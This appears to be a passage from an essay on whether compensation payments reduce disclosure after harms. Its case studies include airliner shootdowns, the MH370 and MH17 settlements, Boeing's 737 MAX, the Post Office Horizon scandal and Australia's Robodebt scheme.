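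Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice on 17 May 1989, alleging breaches of two aviation treaties. Two months later the United States set the amounts of the compensation Reagan had promised. It offered $250,000 for each victim who had worked full time and $100,000 for each of the others, provided that Iran named an acceptable intermediary to distribute the money (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers Up to $250,000 for Each Death on Iran Jet* (1989)). It asked five other governments to pass the offer to their own citizens' families. A State Department spokesman complained that Iran had ignored repeated requests for information about the Iranian families.

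Andreas Lowenfeld, an American law professor, argued that year that a state that shoots down an airliner should be responsible whether or not anyone was at fault, so holding it responsible did not require condemning the crew. A state that accepted this principle would have had much less reason to argue about altitudes and air corridors, but the United States never accepted it.

The two governments settled in February 1996. The International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* allotted $61.8 million to the heirs of 248 Iranian victims. *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet*, Briscoe's Associated Press report, put the payments at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. These figures match the total exactly if the negotiators counted 164 of the victims as wage earners. On the same count, the 1989 offer would have come to $49.4 million. American consumer prices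 rose by about a quarter in between, so after inflation the families as a group received almost exactly what Washington had offered nearly seven years earlier.

The agreement notes that the United States had called the shooting a terrible human tragedy and expressed deep regret, but it does not describe what happened. Iran released the United States from every claim connected with the case and agreed to cover the cost of any later claim Iran itself might bring. The parties agreed that the settlement would set no legal precedent. The main text has no confidentiality clause and no release by the families themselves, though the unpublished annex on distributing the money may have called for such a release.

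The payment was part of a larger package that also settled old banking disputes, so each government could describe it as it liked. The State Department said no money would go to Iran's government. Tehran announced the whole sum as a payment to Iran, and its news agency reported that $30 million of it was for the lost aircraft, which American officials denied.

The settlement ended the case before the judges could rule on the facts, but the court published the written arguments in *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*. By 1992 the United States had acknowledged the ship's position in its legal briefs, a disclosure that a quick settlement in 1989 might have prevented. This is the case's best support for the silence hypothesis, but it is modest, since the aviation agency had already published the position.

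Otherwise, payment seems to have had almost no bearing on disclosure. The Iranian families had received nothing when the main facts came out, so payment had not bought their silence. The offer did not make the government more candid either. By mid-July 1988 the United States had promised to pay and had denied liability, a combination that ought to make honesty easier, but it still kept the ship's position from its own public for four years. Iran's lawsuit gave the government a legal reason to be careful from May 1989, but it was already withholding the position before then.

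The Naval Institute article suggests other motives. The shooting happened four months before a presidential election, and Vice President George Bush, who was running, had told the United Nations that the Vincennes had gone to help a neutral ship under attack. A full account would have embarrassed him and raised questions about the ship's training and about the admiral who gave Rogers permission to fire. Paying the victims would not have removed any of these worries.

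### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, the pilots of two American F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi gunships and shot them down. They killed all 26 people aboard, including American, British, French, Turkish and Kurdish personnel. An American radar plane was controlling the airspace at the time.

Pentagon officials acknowledged the same day that American fighters had shot down American helicopters, which would have been hard to conceal. That July the Air Force published the findings of its investigation board. The board found that the fighter pilots had misidentified the helicopters, the controllers on the radar plane had failed to warn the pilots, and the helicopters had been using the wrong identification code for the area. A court-martial acquitted one of the controllers in 1995.

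Defense Secretary William Perry approved $100,000 for the family of each foreign victim. Braid, a reporter for *The Independent*, described the offer to the families of two British officers as an ex gratia payment of £66,000 each. The American families received only the standard military death benefits, which in some cases came to as little as $10,000, according to *Prepared Statement*, the congressional testimony of Cornelia Bass, whose son was among the dead. She pointed out that the foreign families had received the $100,000 on top of whatever their own governments paid. Bass and the other relatives objected only to the difference, not to the foreign families being paid.

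*Blackhawk Incident Legal Questions* (1996), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that the $100,000 payments to the foreign families were a humanitarian gesture to convey regret, which Perry had made at his own discretion and outside the claims acts. It also found that excluding the American families did not violate the Civil Rights Act. Neither group had a legal right to the money, so the American families had no legal ground for complaint.

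The American families could not turn to the courts either. In *Feres v. United States* (1950) the Supreme Court held that the government is not liable for injuries members of the armed forces suffer in the course of their service, and lower courts have applied the rule to their families' claims. Military Times' *Military medical malpractice victims could see payouts from Defense Department* (2019) reports the Pentagon's reasons for defending the rule. Officials argued that death gratuities already compensate families and that lawsuits would lead judges to second-guess decisions made in battle. They also argued that lawsuits would put different values on different service members' deaths, though Perry's payments had already put different values on deaths in the same two helicopters. In 2019 Congress made an exception for medical malpractice, but patients and their families can file claims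 only with the Defense Department, which also decides them.

Without a lawsuit, the families had no access to discovery and had to rely on official inquiries and Congress. A Senate subcommittee investigated, but the Pentagon resisted its attempts to interview some of the people involved. In 1997 the audit office reviewed the Air Force's work. It found no evidence that commanders had improperly influenced the investigators, but it criticised the Air Force report for leaving out some of the fighter pilots' responsibilities. The House Subcommittee on Immigration and Claims later held a hearing on two bills to pay the American families sums comparable to what the foreign families had received.

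Payment did not replace disclosure in this case, because the Air Force published its main findings within three months. The later scrutiny is harder to interpret. The Americans, who had received least, kept pressing for more information, as the silence hypothesis would predict. But they were also voters who could lobby their members of Congress, and the families in Turkey or Kurdistan had no such access. Some of the American relatives would surely have kept pressing even if the Pentagon had paid everyone $100,000 in 1994. Bass wrote that her loss had given her the strength to seek justice for her son, and she was not asking only for money.

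### Iran's offer after Flight PS752

In January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 shortly after take-off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. The United States had mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. For three days, Iranian officials blamed a technical fault. They admitted the truth on 11 January, after videos of the missile had circulated and Western governments had said their intelligence pointed to a shootdown.

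In December 2020 Iran's cabinet offered $150,000 to the family of each person killed when Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner that January. The 1996 settlement over Iran Air Flight 655, which the United States had shot down, set the same figure for Iranian victims who were not wage earners. Ukraine objected that the two countries should negotiate any compensation, and that Iran first had to explain the cause fully and bring those responsible to justice. Canada, which had lost dozens of citizens, also did not consider the matter closed. Iran's final report, published in March 2021, blamed human error by the crew of a misaligned missile launcher. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom considered the report inadequate, and in 2023 they took Iran to the International Court of Justice.

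The payment offer came almost a year after the admission, so it did not prompt the admission. The governments acted as if the offer might replace further disclosure, and turned it down for that reason. They could refuse because they did not need the $150,000. A family deciding alone would have been under more pressure to accept, and would have had much less chance of getting an explanation by refusing. Governments that bargain on behalf of victims can therefore make it harder for the payer to use money to avoid explaining, though the families may wait a long time for any payment.

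### Condolence payments in Iraq and Afghanistan

Most civilians whom armed forces kill by mistake die in small incidents with no reporters nearby. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American commanders often gave the victims' families cash, which the army called condolence or solatia payments. The usual limit was about $2,500 per death, although commanders could sometimes pay more.

The law allowed larger payments for accidents outside combat. A U.S. statute lets claims commissions pay up to $100,000 for harm that American forces cause abroad in noncombat activities, to maintain friendly relations. The family of a man who died under an army truck on a supply run could therefore file a claim for many times what the family of a man shot in a firefight was likely to receive. Payments in Iraq still totaled $5 million in 2004 and $20 million in 2005, according to Congressman John Murtha.

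Payments on this scale leave records that can serve as a form of disclosure. In 2007 the American Civil Liberties Union published hundreds of claims files, obtained from the army under freedom of information law, with accounts of individual shootings and road deaths. Congress has since made the records more systematic. Under provisions printed with the U.S. Code's *Sec. 2733*, a local commander must take legal advice before making an ex gratia payment and keep a written record of every payment offered or denied. The Secretary of Defense reports to the congressional defence committees each year on how well the payments work.

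Recording refusals matters because a list of payments alone would omit every family that a commander turned away. But the record begins only when someone considers paying, so Congress does not learn of incidents that never reach a commander, such as deaths the army never looks into.

The best-known evidence on whether the payments did any good comes from the political scientist Daniel Silverman. His *Too Late to Apologize?* (2020) compared American condolence spending and insurgent attacks across different parts of Iraq, and found that higher spending was associated with less violence afterwards. Commanders chose where to pay, so some of the difference may be due to the places and the officers rather than the money. The result still suggests that even small sums, paid without an admission of fault, can change how people respond to a serious wrong. But because Silverman measured attacks, his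 data can't show whether the families who took the money ever learned why their relatives had died.

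## Payments by airlines and aircraft makers after crashes

Airlines often pay bereaved families within weeks of a crash. Their lawyers have little reason to object, because under Article 28 of the Montreal Convention, advance payments "shall not constitute a recognition of liability", and the airline may offset them against later damages. The convention, in full ICAO's *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules for International Carriage by Air* (1999), governs claims over most international flights.

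Article 28 covers lost wages as well as hospital bills and applies before anyone has made a claim, so it has neither of the gaps in the American rules of evidence.

The treaty requires an airline to pay early only if national law does. European Union law does, under Article 5 of the Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 2027/97* (1997). An airline licensed in a member state must pay within 15 days of establishing who is entitled to the money, and the amount depends on the family's hardship. The minimum after a death is 16,000 special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit), or roughly $22,000. The airline normally can't reclaim the money unless it paid the wrong person or the passenger's or claimant's own negligence contributed to the harm. Passenger ship operators have a similar duty, with a minimum of €21,000, under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation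 (EC) No 392/2009* (2009).

An early payment also costs the airline little, because it would probably owe the money anyway. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline is strictly liable for a passenger's death up to a threshold, currently about 150,000 special drawing rights. It can avoid liability above that amount only by proving that it wasn't negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. An airline that wants to limit what it pays therefore has to produce evidence rather than stay silent. The treaty also rules out punitive damages. But it covers only passengers' claims against airlines, not claims against manufacturers or claims by people on the ground.

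Neither the treaty nor the EU regulation covers what an airline may ask of a family before paying. An airline that must match its payment to hardship needs to know about the family's income and dependants, and it will argue over the same facts when final damages are set. Airlines and families have disagreed over such requests more than once.

### MH370

Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370 vanished on 8 March 2014 on its way from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people aboard, 153 of them Chinese passengers. Three days later the airline offered each family 31,000 yuan, about $5,000, as financial assistance. The Chinese relatives did not take it. Capital FM (2014) reported that the head of the airline's team in Beijing denied they had rejected the money and said they had asked the airline to "review" the terms of the acceptance form. One relative said the families weren't really interested in money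 and wanted the passengers back.

In early May the airline promised a further $50,000 per passenger as an advance on compensation, in a notice pasted on the door of a hotel ballroom in Beijing (Malay Mail, 2014). By mid-June it had paid six Malaysian families and one Chinese family. The families of 127 Chinese passengers said they would refuse the money, partly because they thought the airline should support them while the search continued (Claims Journal, 2014). Some relatives still hoped the passengers were alive and may have found an advance on a death claim hard to accept on any terms.

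Danica Weeks, whose husband was on the flight, also turned down the $50,000. She told reporters that the airline had asked her to complete a detailed questionnaire first, and that she declined after taking legal advice (NZ Herald). The airline replied that it had made the offer in good faith, with no hidden conditions, and that it understood why some families hesitated.

The treaty gives families two years to sue, and many sued as the deadline approached. By then the airline's business had moved to a new company, and some relatives feared that the old one would be unable to pay damages (Fortune's *Families of Missing MH370 Passengers Are Suing the Airline*, 2016). In July 2018 the official investigators reported that they were "unable to determine the real cause for the disappearance", and that November an American court dismissed 40 complaints because they belonged in Malaysia (Holland &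 Knight's *MDL Court Dismisses Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370 Cases on FNC Grounds*, 2018). By April 2019, 130 families had settled, while 109 had received only part of the money and were still negotiating (Creedy, *More than 400 MH370, MH17 compensation claims settled*, 2019).

Some settlements in Malaysia ended the litigation without meeting the families' other demands. In one case, the relatives of a couple who died on flight MH370 had asked for money and an "open, unequivocal and unreserved apology". Free Malaysia Today's *Govt to pay RM1.3mil to family of two MH370 victims* (2021) reports that the government and the aviation authority settled the suit for RM1.3 million without admitting liability. The reported terms include no apology.

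In Beijing, relatives of MH370 victims filed 78 cases from 2016, asking for damages and a fund to continue the search (City News Service, *2.9m Yuan Each for 8 MH370 Victim Families*, 2025). Forty-seven ended in settlements. In December 2025 the court ordered the airline to pay 2.9 million yuan, about $410,000, to each of eight families (Fisayo-Bambi, *Chinese court orders Malaysian Airlines to pay damages to families*, 2025). Another 23 cases remained open.

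Two of the eight families appealed, and the court heard them in private in July 2026. Jiang Hui, whose mother was on the plane, complained that the first court had "merely ruled on the amount of compensation". He wanted the facts established (The Straits Times' *Flight MH370 families want ‘facts’ as China court hears appeal* (2026)). Because the treaty imposes strict liability, a court can award damages without knowing why a plane was lost. This made it easier for these families to win money, but it also meant the judges had no need to investigate.

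The airline kept talking to the Chinese families. Its former crisis director counts 45 monthly meetings in Beijing since June 2015, and says relatives occupied the airline's office there for 11 days that month, which the news never reported (Sharuji (2024), in *Family Assistance for MH370 & MH17 Tragedies*). But the airline could not tell them what had happened. Any new facts will probably come from the search, which resumed on 6 December 2026, according to CGTN's *Search for missing MH370 plane resumes, families say* (2026).

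### MH17

On 17 July 2014 a Russian-made missile brought down another Malaysia Airlines plane, Flight MH17, over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people aboard. Within days the airline offered each family $5,000 as goodwill. In *MH17 Incident* (2014), it promised that the money would not reduce the families' final compensation or affect their right to claim. The airline may have learned from the trouble over its form in March. In August it added a $50,000 advance, which did count towards the final sum (Dutch News' *MH17 next of kin to receive advance; more victims identified* (2014)).

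A later offer looked much worse. In a letter dated 5 October 2015, the airline invited families to share a RM10 million donation from Petronas, Malaysia's state oil company, which came to about RM30,000 each. The offer expired on 15 October, two days after the Dutch Safety Board was due to publish its final report on the crash. Jerry Skinner, a lawyer for some of the families, said they would also have to indemnify the airline, covering its losses if other people sued it. He called the offer the "dirtiest thing" he had seen (Malay Mail, 2015). The airline had not commented when the article appeared.

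By July 2016, 85% of claims had been settled, all "on confidential terms", according to one of the families' lawyers in DW's *Malaysia Airlines settles damages over MH17* (2016). An Australian couple who had lost three children and a grandfather withdrew their suit in 2017 after a confidential settlement. The airline said that compensating relatives was in no way an admission of liability (Arab News' *Malaysia Airlines reaches settlement with family over MH17* (2017)). By April 2019 the families of 282 victims had settled, and 16 claims remained.

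The public knows a great deal about MH17 despite the many confidential settlements, contrary to what the silence hypothesis predicts. The Dutch Safety Board identified the type of missile in 2015, and criminal investigators traced the launcher to Russia the following year. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence. The Dutch state paid for this work, so none of it relied on the families' claims against the airline. The Netherlands has spent more than €220 million on the disaster, and Russia is now delaying the proceedings over compensation (The Hague Insider's *Dutch government’s MH17 costs rise to €220 million* (2026)).

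Malaysia Airlines had little to hide about the missile, but it was open to criticism for flying over a war zone. The Safety Board examined that decision too, and reported that the airline had relied on the airspace being open without assessing the risk further.

### Air India Flight 171

Air India Flight 171 crashed into a medical college's buildings shortly after leaving Ahmedabad for London on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. That day the Tata Group, the conglomerate that controls Air India, promised 10 million rupees (about $116,000) to the family of each person killed. Two days later the airline added an interim payment of 2.5 million rupees (about $29,000), which it would deduct from final compensation. The families of people killed on the ground received both offers, although the Montreal Convention gives them no claim.

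The dispute that followed closely resembled the one over Danica Weeks's questionnaire. Stewarts, a London law firm representing some of the families, accused Air India of pressing relatives to complete a form before it would pay them. The form asked whether they had depended financially on the person who died, and the lawyers warned that the airline could later use the answers to reduce the relatives' compensation. Air India rejected the accusation and said it needed to confirm family relationships to pay the right people. Both accounts could be true. An airline needs to know whom to pay, but answers about dependency also help it work out how much it will owe. The lawyers would have had much less to object to if the form had asked only for proof of identity and kinship.

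The argument over the form didn't delay the technical findings. In a preliminary report published a month after the crash, India's accident investigators found that both engines' fuel switches had moved to cut-off just after take-off. One pilot had asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other had denied doing so. The investigators didn't say who or what had moved the switches. In September 2025 four families sued Boeing, which built the plane, and Honeywell, which made the switches, in an American court.

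### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Manufacturers have no equivalent of Article 28, but Boeing has paid families early and without conditions. Two of its 737 MAX jets crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

In July 2019 Boeing pledged $100 million to the victims' families and communities. A spokesman said the money was "absolutely independent from the lawsuits" (Fortune, 2019). Half went into a fund that paid about $144,000 to each family, and its administrator confirmed that claimants didn't have to give up their right to sue (DW). The payment was purely ex gratia under the definitions used here. Around the same time, Boeing settled the first lawsuits over the Indonesian crash confidentially and without admitting liability.

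Meanwhile Boeing was withholding information from its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to American prosecutors, Boeing had misled the FAA about MCAS while the agency was deciding how much training pilots would need. The FAA believed that the software operated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and left it out of its training report, so pilots' manuals didn't mention it either. Boeing later blamed two low-level employees, one of whom a jury acquitted (Fortune, 2024). In a 2016 message, one of the two told the other that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing gave this message to prosecutors early in 2019 but not to the FAA until October, three months after announcing its payments to the families. The head of the FAA demanded an explanation for the delay.

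Boeing had a commercial motive for the original concealment. Airlines wanted a plane that their existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required that training. Fear of liability can't explain the concealment, because nobody had yet been hurt. The prosecution and the lawsuits may well have contributed to the later delay. Paying the families generously did not make the company open with the FAA.

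The payments left the families free to sue, but the lawsuits revealed less than one might expect. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating most of the families in the Ethiopian case, who in return gave up their claim to punitive damages. Trials could then decide only how much each family should receive, so Boeing's executives no longer had to answer to a jury for their decisions. A full admission of liability can therefore limit disclosure as much as a settlement that denies liability. The public learned most of the story from accident investigators, journalists, prosecutors and a congressional committee that obtained Boeing's internal records.

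The Justice Department also settled with Boeing, through a deferred prosecution agreement in 2021. It later revived the case, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the case over the objections of some families (Michigan Public's *DOJ confirms it has a deal with Boeing to drop prosecution* (2025)). A judge dismissed it that November, so Boeing never faced a public trial.

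### Keeping the investigation apart from the money

After most serious crashes, the investigators who establish the cause have no part in deciding who pays compensation. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where the plane crashed normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based, may each send a representative, who can see the evidence and comment on the draft report. Investigators should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. Annex 13 also protects cockpit recordings and witness statements from use outside the investigation, unless an authority decides that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the harm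 to future investigations.

In the United States, section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars anyone from using any part of a National Transportation Safety Board report on an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages arising from it. In practice, the bar applies to the Board's analysis and its finding of probable cause. Judges generally allow the investigators' separate factual reports, so a family can still use what the flight recorders showed, but its lawyers have to prove the cause with their own experts.

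This rule gives the technical explanation some protection that ordinary evidence law does not. A manufacturer's engineers can help the Board work out why a part failed, knowing that the jury won't read the Board's conclusion. The Board invites airlines and manufacturers to contribute technical staff as "parties" to the investigation, but excludes lawyers and insurers. Companies have good reason to join, because otherwise they would learn about the evidence later than their competitors.

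The research institute RAND warned in a review of the Board, published around 2000, that companies facing lawsuits have an interest in steering an investigation they take part in. Such companies can also be slow to help. Two months after a door panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, the Board's chair told senators that Boeing still hadn't supplied the names of the workers who dealt with such doors. Boeing provided them soon afterwards. The Board could apply this pressure because it didn't depend on Boeing for money and didn't need the victims to sue.

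Comparing Europe with the United States helps to separate the effect of early payment from that of independent investigation. EU law has required advance payments since 1998, while American law leaves them to the airline. There is no sign that American crashes stay more obscure than European ones, which suggests that these payments are not what keeps information flowing. The comparison is crude, because American airlines often pay early by choice, but the case histories lead to the same conclusion. Investigators explained MH17 although almost every family had settled confidentially, while Boeing concealed facts from the FAA although its fund had not paid anyone to stay silent. After Iran shot down Flight PS752, it ran the inquiry itself, and its offer of money didn't make its report any fuller.

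Early payment probably helps aviation in a more limited way, by covering families' food and housing during an investigation that takes a year or more. Fewer of them then have to accept a poor settlement before the findings are published. The Petronas offer shows why that timing matters. For 45 days after a crash in the United States, American law also bars lawyers and potential defendants from approaching families uninvited about a claim.

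#### Reporting near misses

American aviation relies on the Aviation Safety Reporting System to learn about near misses. The system grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misreading the same instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

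The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the scheme to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, whose analysts remove the names before adding them to a public database. The FAA still pays for the system but can't use the reports to enforce its rules unless they concern accidents or crimes.

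People who report also receive limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it still records it, but doesn't fine the person or suspend their licence, provided they reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the person must have had no other in the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover accidents, crimes or lawsuits. NASA has received more than two million reports on these terms, although nobody knows how many near misses go unreported.

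This system involves no payments, and there is usually no victim to compensate. People report because the body that receives the information can't punish them, and the body that can punish them has promised to hold back.

The MAX crashes show the limits of such a system. In November 2018, after the first crash, an American airline captain used it to complain that the MAX's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The complaint reached the database, but the planes kept flying until the second crash four months later. Companies have a comparable option. The FAA will usually waive the fine if an airline or manufacturer promptly reports and corrects its own violation. Boeing could have reported MCAS this way, but it would probably then have had to provide simulator training for every MAX pilot and a discount for Southwest, and a waived fine would not have covered those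 expenses.

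## Payments for harm done by government computer systems

Independent investigators start collecting evidence within hours of a plane crash, but nobody does this when government software wrongly tells people that they owe money. The body that runs the software usually handles the complaints, and it also holds the records that would show whether they are right.

Three cases show how payment and disclosure work in those conditions: the Post Office's Horizon system in Britain, the Robodebt scheme in Australia and the Dutch childcare benefits affair. Only the Dutch authorities used machine learning. Horizon was conventional accounting software with bugs, and Robodebt applied a fixed calculation to tax records. All three are relevant to AI because officials trusted a computer's output over people's own accounts of their finances and left those people to prove the output wrong.

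### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office, which the British government owns, began installing its Horizon accounting software in branches in September 1999. Contractors called postmasters run most of the branches, and the Post Office required them to make up any shortfalls in their accounts. Bugs in Horizon sometimes produced shortfalls that existed only in the software. Until autumn 2013, the Post Office also prosecuted people based on Horizon's figures. Courts convicted many hundreds of innocent people, and thousands more paid money they didn't owe.

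Postmasters complained about Horizon almost as soon as it arrived. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), found that some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, had known before the rollout that the system could show false losses, and that a number of senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that it made such errors. The Post Office in effect maintained that the data was always accurate.

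One early payment kept useful evidence from other postmasters. In 2004 Jason Coyne, an independent computer expert, advised that the Horizon equipment in the Lancashire branch run by postmistress Julie Wolstenholme was clearly defective. The Post Office settled the case with her for £187,000 on confidential terms. Three years later another postmaster, Lee Castleton, argued in the High Court without a lawyer that his losses were errors created by Horizon. The court rejected his defence, which Coyne's opinion would have helped, and ordered him to pay about £321,000 in costs.

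Campaigners formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance in 2009, and about 555 postmasters eventually sued as a group. In March 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled for them on the meaning of their contracts. That December the Post Office agreed to settle for £57.75 million. Roughly £46 million went to the claimants' lawyers and the investors who funded the case, leaving about £21,000 for each claimant. According to the inquiry, people recognised almost immediately that these sums were a fraction of what the claimants had lost.

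The settlement came too late to hide much, because Fraser had already heard the technical evidence. He published his second judgment five days after the parties announced their deal. In it, he found that Horizon's bugs could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. If the Post Office had offered the same money before the trial, the claimants might well have taken it, and there would have been no judgment.

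The payment did not lead the Post Office to disclose everything it knew. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising it, had warned that a Fujitsu engineer who gave evidence for the prosecution had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office stopped prosecuting postmasters that year but didn't explain why to the people it had already convicted. It had to disclose Clarke's advice in the criminal appeals in November 2020. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions the following April.

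The government set up the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry in September 2020. According to the inquiry's timeline, it became statutory in June 2021, which gave its chair the power to compel witnesses and documents. In his *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), the chair wrote in July that the five remaining volumes of his report were still some months from completion. They will cover who knew what and when, so the full official account will appear more than 25 years after the first complaints.

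### The later Horizon schemes

The 2019 settlement led to a scheme for postmasters who had not sued. The Post Office launched it in May 2020, expecting a few hundred claims. It had received 2,523 by that November and couldn't afford them. The government took over the funding, but the two sides did not formally agree to this until March 2021, and no claimant could receive an offer before then.

The Post Office ran the scheme. Its employees decided who was eligible, and applicants couldn't appeal those decisions to anyone independent. Independent panels made non-binding recommendations on how much to offer. The scheme didn't cover legal fees, because the Post Office wanted people to be able to claim without lawyers. But it published no guidance on claiming for consequential losses, such as the collapse of a business, until about four months after the launch. By then, many people had already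 applied without knowing what they could ask for.

The scheme let postmasters who had never sued seek full compensation, but the 555 litigants who had proved the case against Horizon had given up almost all their claims in return for a small sum. The litigants campaigned for more, and in March 2022 the government agreed to pay them on similar terms. This money was ex gratia in the strict sense, because a binding settlement had extinguished those claims.

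That status helped some recipients. Horizon had bankrupted some postmasters, and their creditors might have claimed the compensation. Catherine Addy, a senior barrister, advised the inquiry that payments under the litigants' scheme would generally not go to creditors, mainly because the government was paying voluntarily and the postmasters had no legal entitlement to the money. The trustee for some of the bankrupt postmasters disagreed, and the minister took the question to court.

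Because payment was voluntary, officials could also refuse it. Citing the "public interest", they denied interim payments to five people whose convictions the courts had quashed. In January 2024 a television drama about the scandal caused a public outcry, and within weeks all five learned they would be treated like everyone else.

In the same month ministers introduced a fixed offer of £75,000 for the litigants, and later extended it to the other scheme. People with quashed convictions could take £600,000. Treasury officials doubted that this was value for money, but the offers sped up payment. By November 2024 nearly all the litigants who had chosen the fixed sum had their money, whereas only about a third of those who asked for an individual assessment had accepted a first offer. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, describes the assessed route as slow and adversarial,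 and blames this more on the Post Office's own approach than on its lawyers.

Paying this quickly reduces disclosure. When one of the litigants accepts £75,000, nobody investigates the claim or asks the Post Office for its records on what the person lost. A postmaster who wants to know what happened in their own branch receives money but no explanation. That may be an excellent outcome for an ordinary claimant who has waited twenty years, and the inquiry was examining the general causes anyway. Without an inquiry, a large programme of fixed payments could close thousands of cases that nobody had examined.

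By the end of July 2026 the schemes had paid about £1,666 million to more than 13,300 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). The shortfall scheme had received 14,609 claims, five out of six of which arrived after March 2021. Some of these people probably came forward because of the fixed offer, and others because they learned from the court cases and the drama that the money had never been missing. The department's *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026) puts the schemes' legal costs at £126.1 million, or 8% of the redress, compared with about 80% of the 2019 settlement. Claimants have until next summer to apply, and the government is now investigating other software that the Post Office used before Horizon (Lloyd (2026), in *Post Office scandal*).

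Fujitsu's position is the closest to that of an AI developer whose customer misuses a faulty product. In January 2024 one of its executives told MPs that the company had a moral obligation to contribute to the compensation, which is the usual justification for an ex gratia payment. But Fujitsu wanted to wait for the inquiry's findings. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee was still urging it to make an interim payment immediately, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. The Post Office's chair issued *We apologise unreservedly* when the inquiry published its first volume, without waiting for the other five.

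### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to look for benefit overpayments. The system took a person's income over a longer period from tax records and divided it evenly among the fortnights in that period. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported while claiming benefits.

Suppose someone earned $26,000 from July to December, lost their job and claimed benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging the earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden $1,000 every fortnight while on benefits. The government then asked for an explanation, which often meant finding old payslips. If the person couldn't supply one, the government declared a debt and could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

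The government had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging. It claimed at least A$1.763 billion in such debts from about 433,000 people, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000. Complaints became widespread in late 2016. Justice Jonathan Beach noted in his June 2026 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that a tribunal had repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, and that the government had received legal advice against it.

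A class action began in November 2019, the month the scheme ended. During the case, the government admitted that the debts had lacked a legal basis and promised to cancel them and refund the money. In November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin, it agreed to pay a further A$112 million without admitting liability. According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of its approval, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), about 394,000 people shared what remained after A$8.4 million in legal costs, or roughly A$260 each. Another 202,000 class members received nothing, but the settlement still released their claims, except for any who had objected and then chose to leave the case.

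Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the deal, called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". He accepted that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

In 2022 a new government set up a Royal Commission, an inquiry with power to compel evidence, which reported in July 2023. It published many thousands of documents, many of which the government had not produced in the class action. The documents showed that in late 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal to Cabinet left out averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. The Commission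 also found that officials had deceived the Ombudsman, the public watchdog whose 2017 report ministers then used to defend the scheme.

With this evidence, two members of the class asked for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement so that they could claim misfeasance in public office, which means that an official knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers and harmed someone. The government settled again in 2025, agreeing to pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the first settlement, of which A$475 million is compensation. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral" in the announcement (Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*). Beach approved the new settlement in June 2026 and, with the government's consent, set aside the orders approving the first one.

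People who repaid some of an unlawful debt can now choose a flat A$1,750 without proving any loss. Others can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them, and anyone with a serious loss can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Relatives made ill by a death to which Robodebt contributed can claim for the first time. The earlier settlement paid people automatically, but this one requires them to register. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that anyone who missed the deadline would lose their entitlement. About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is fewer than a third of the number who received unlawful debts.

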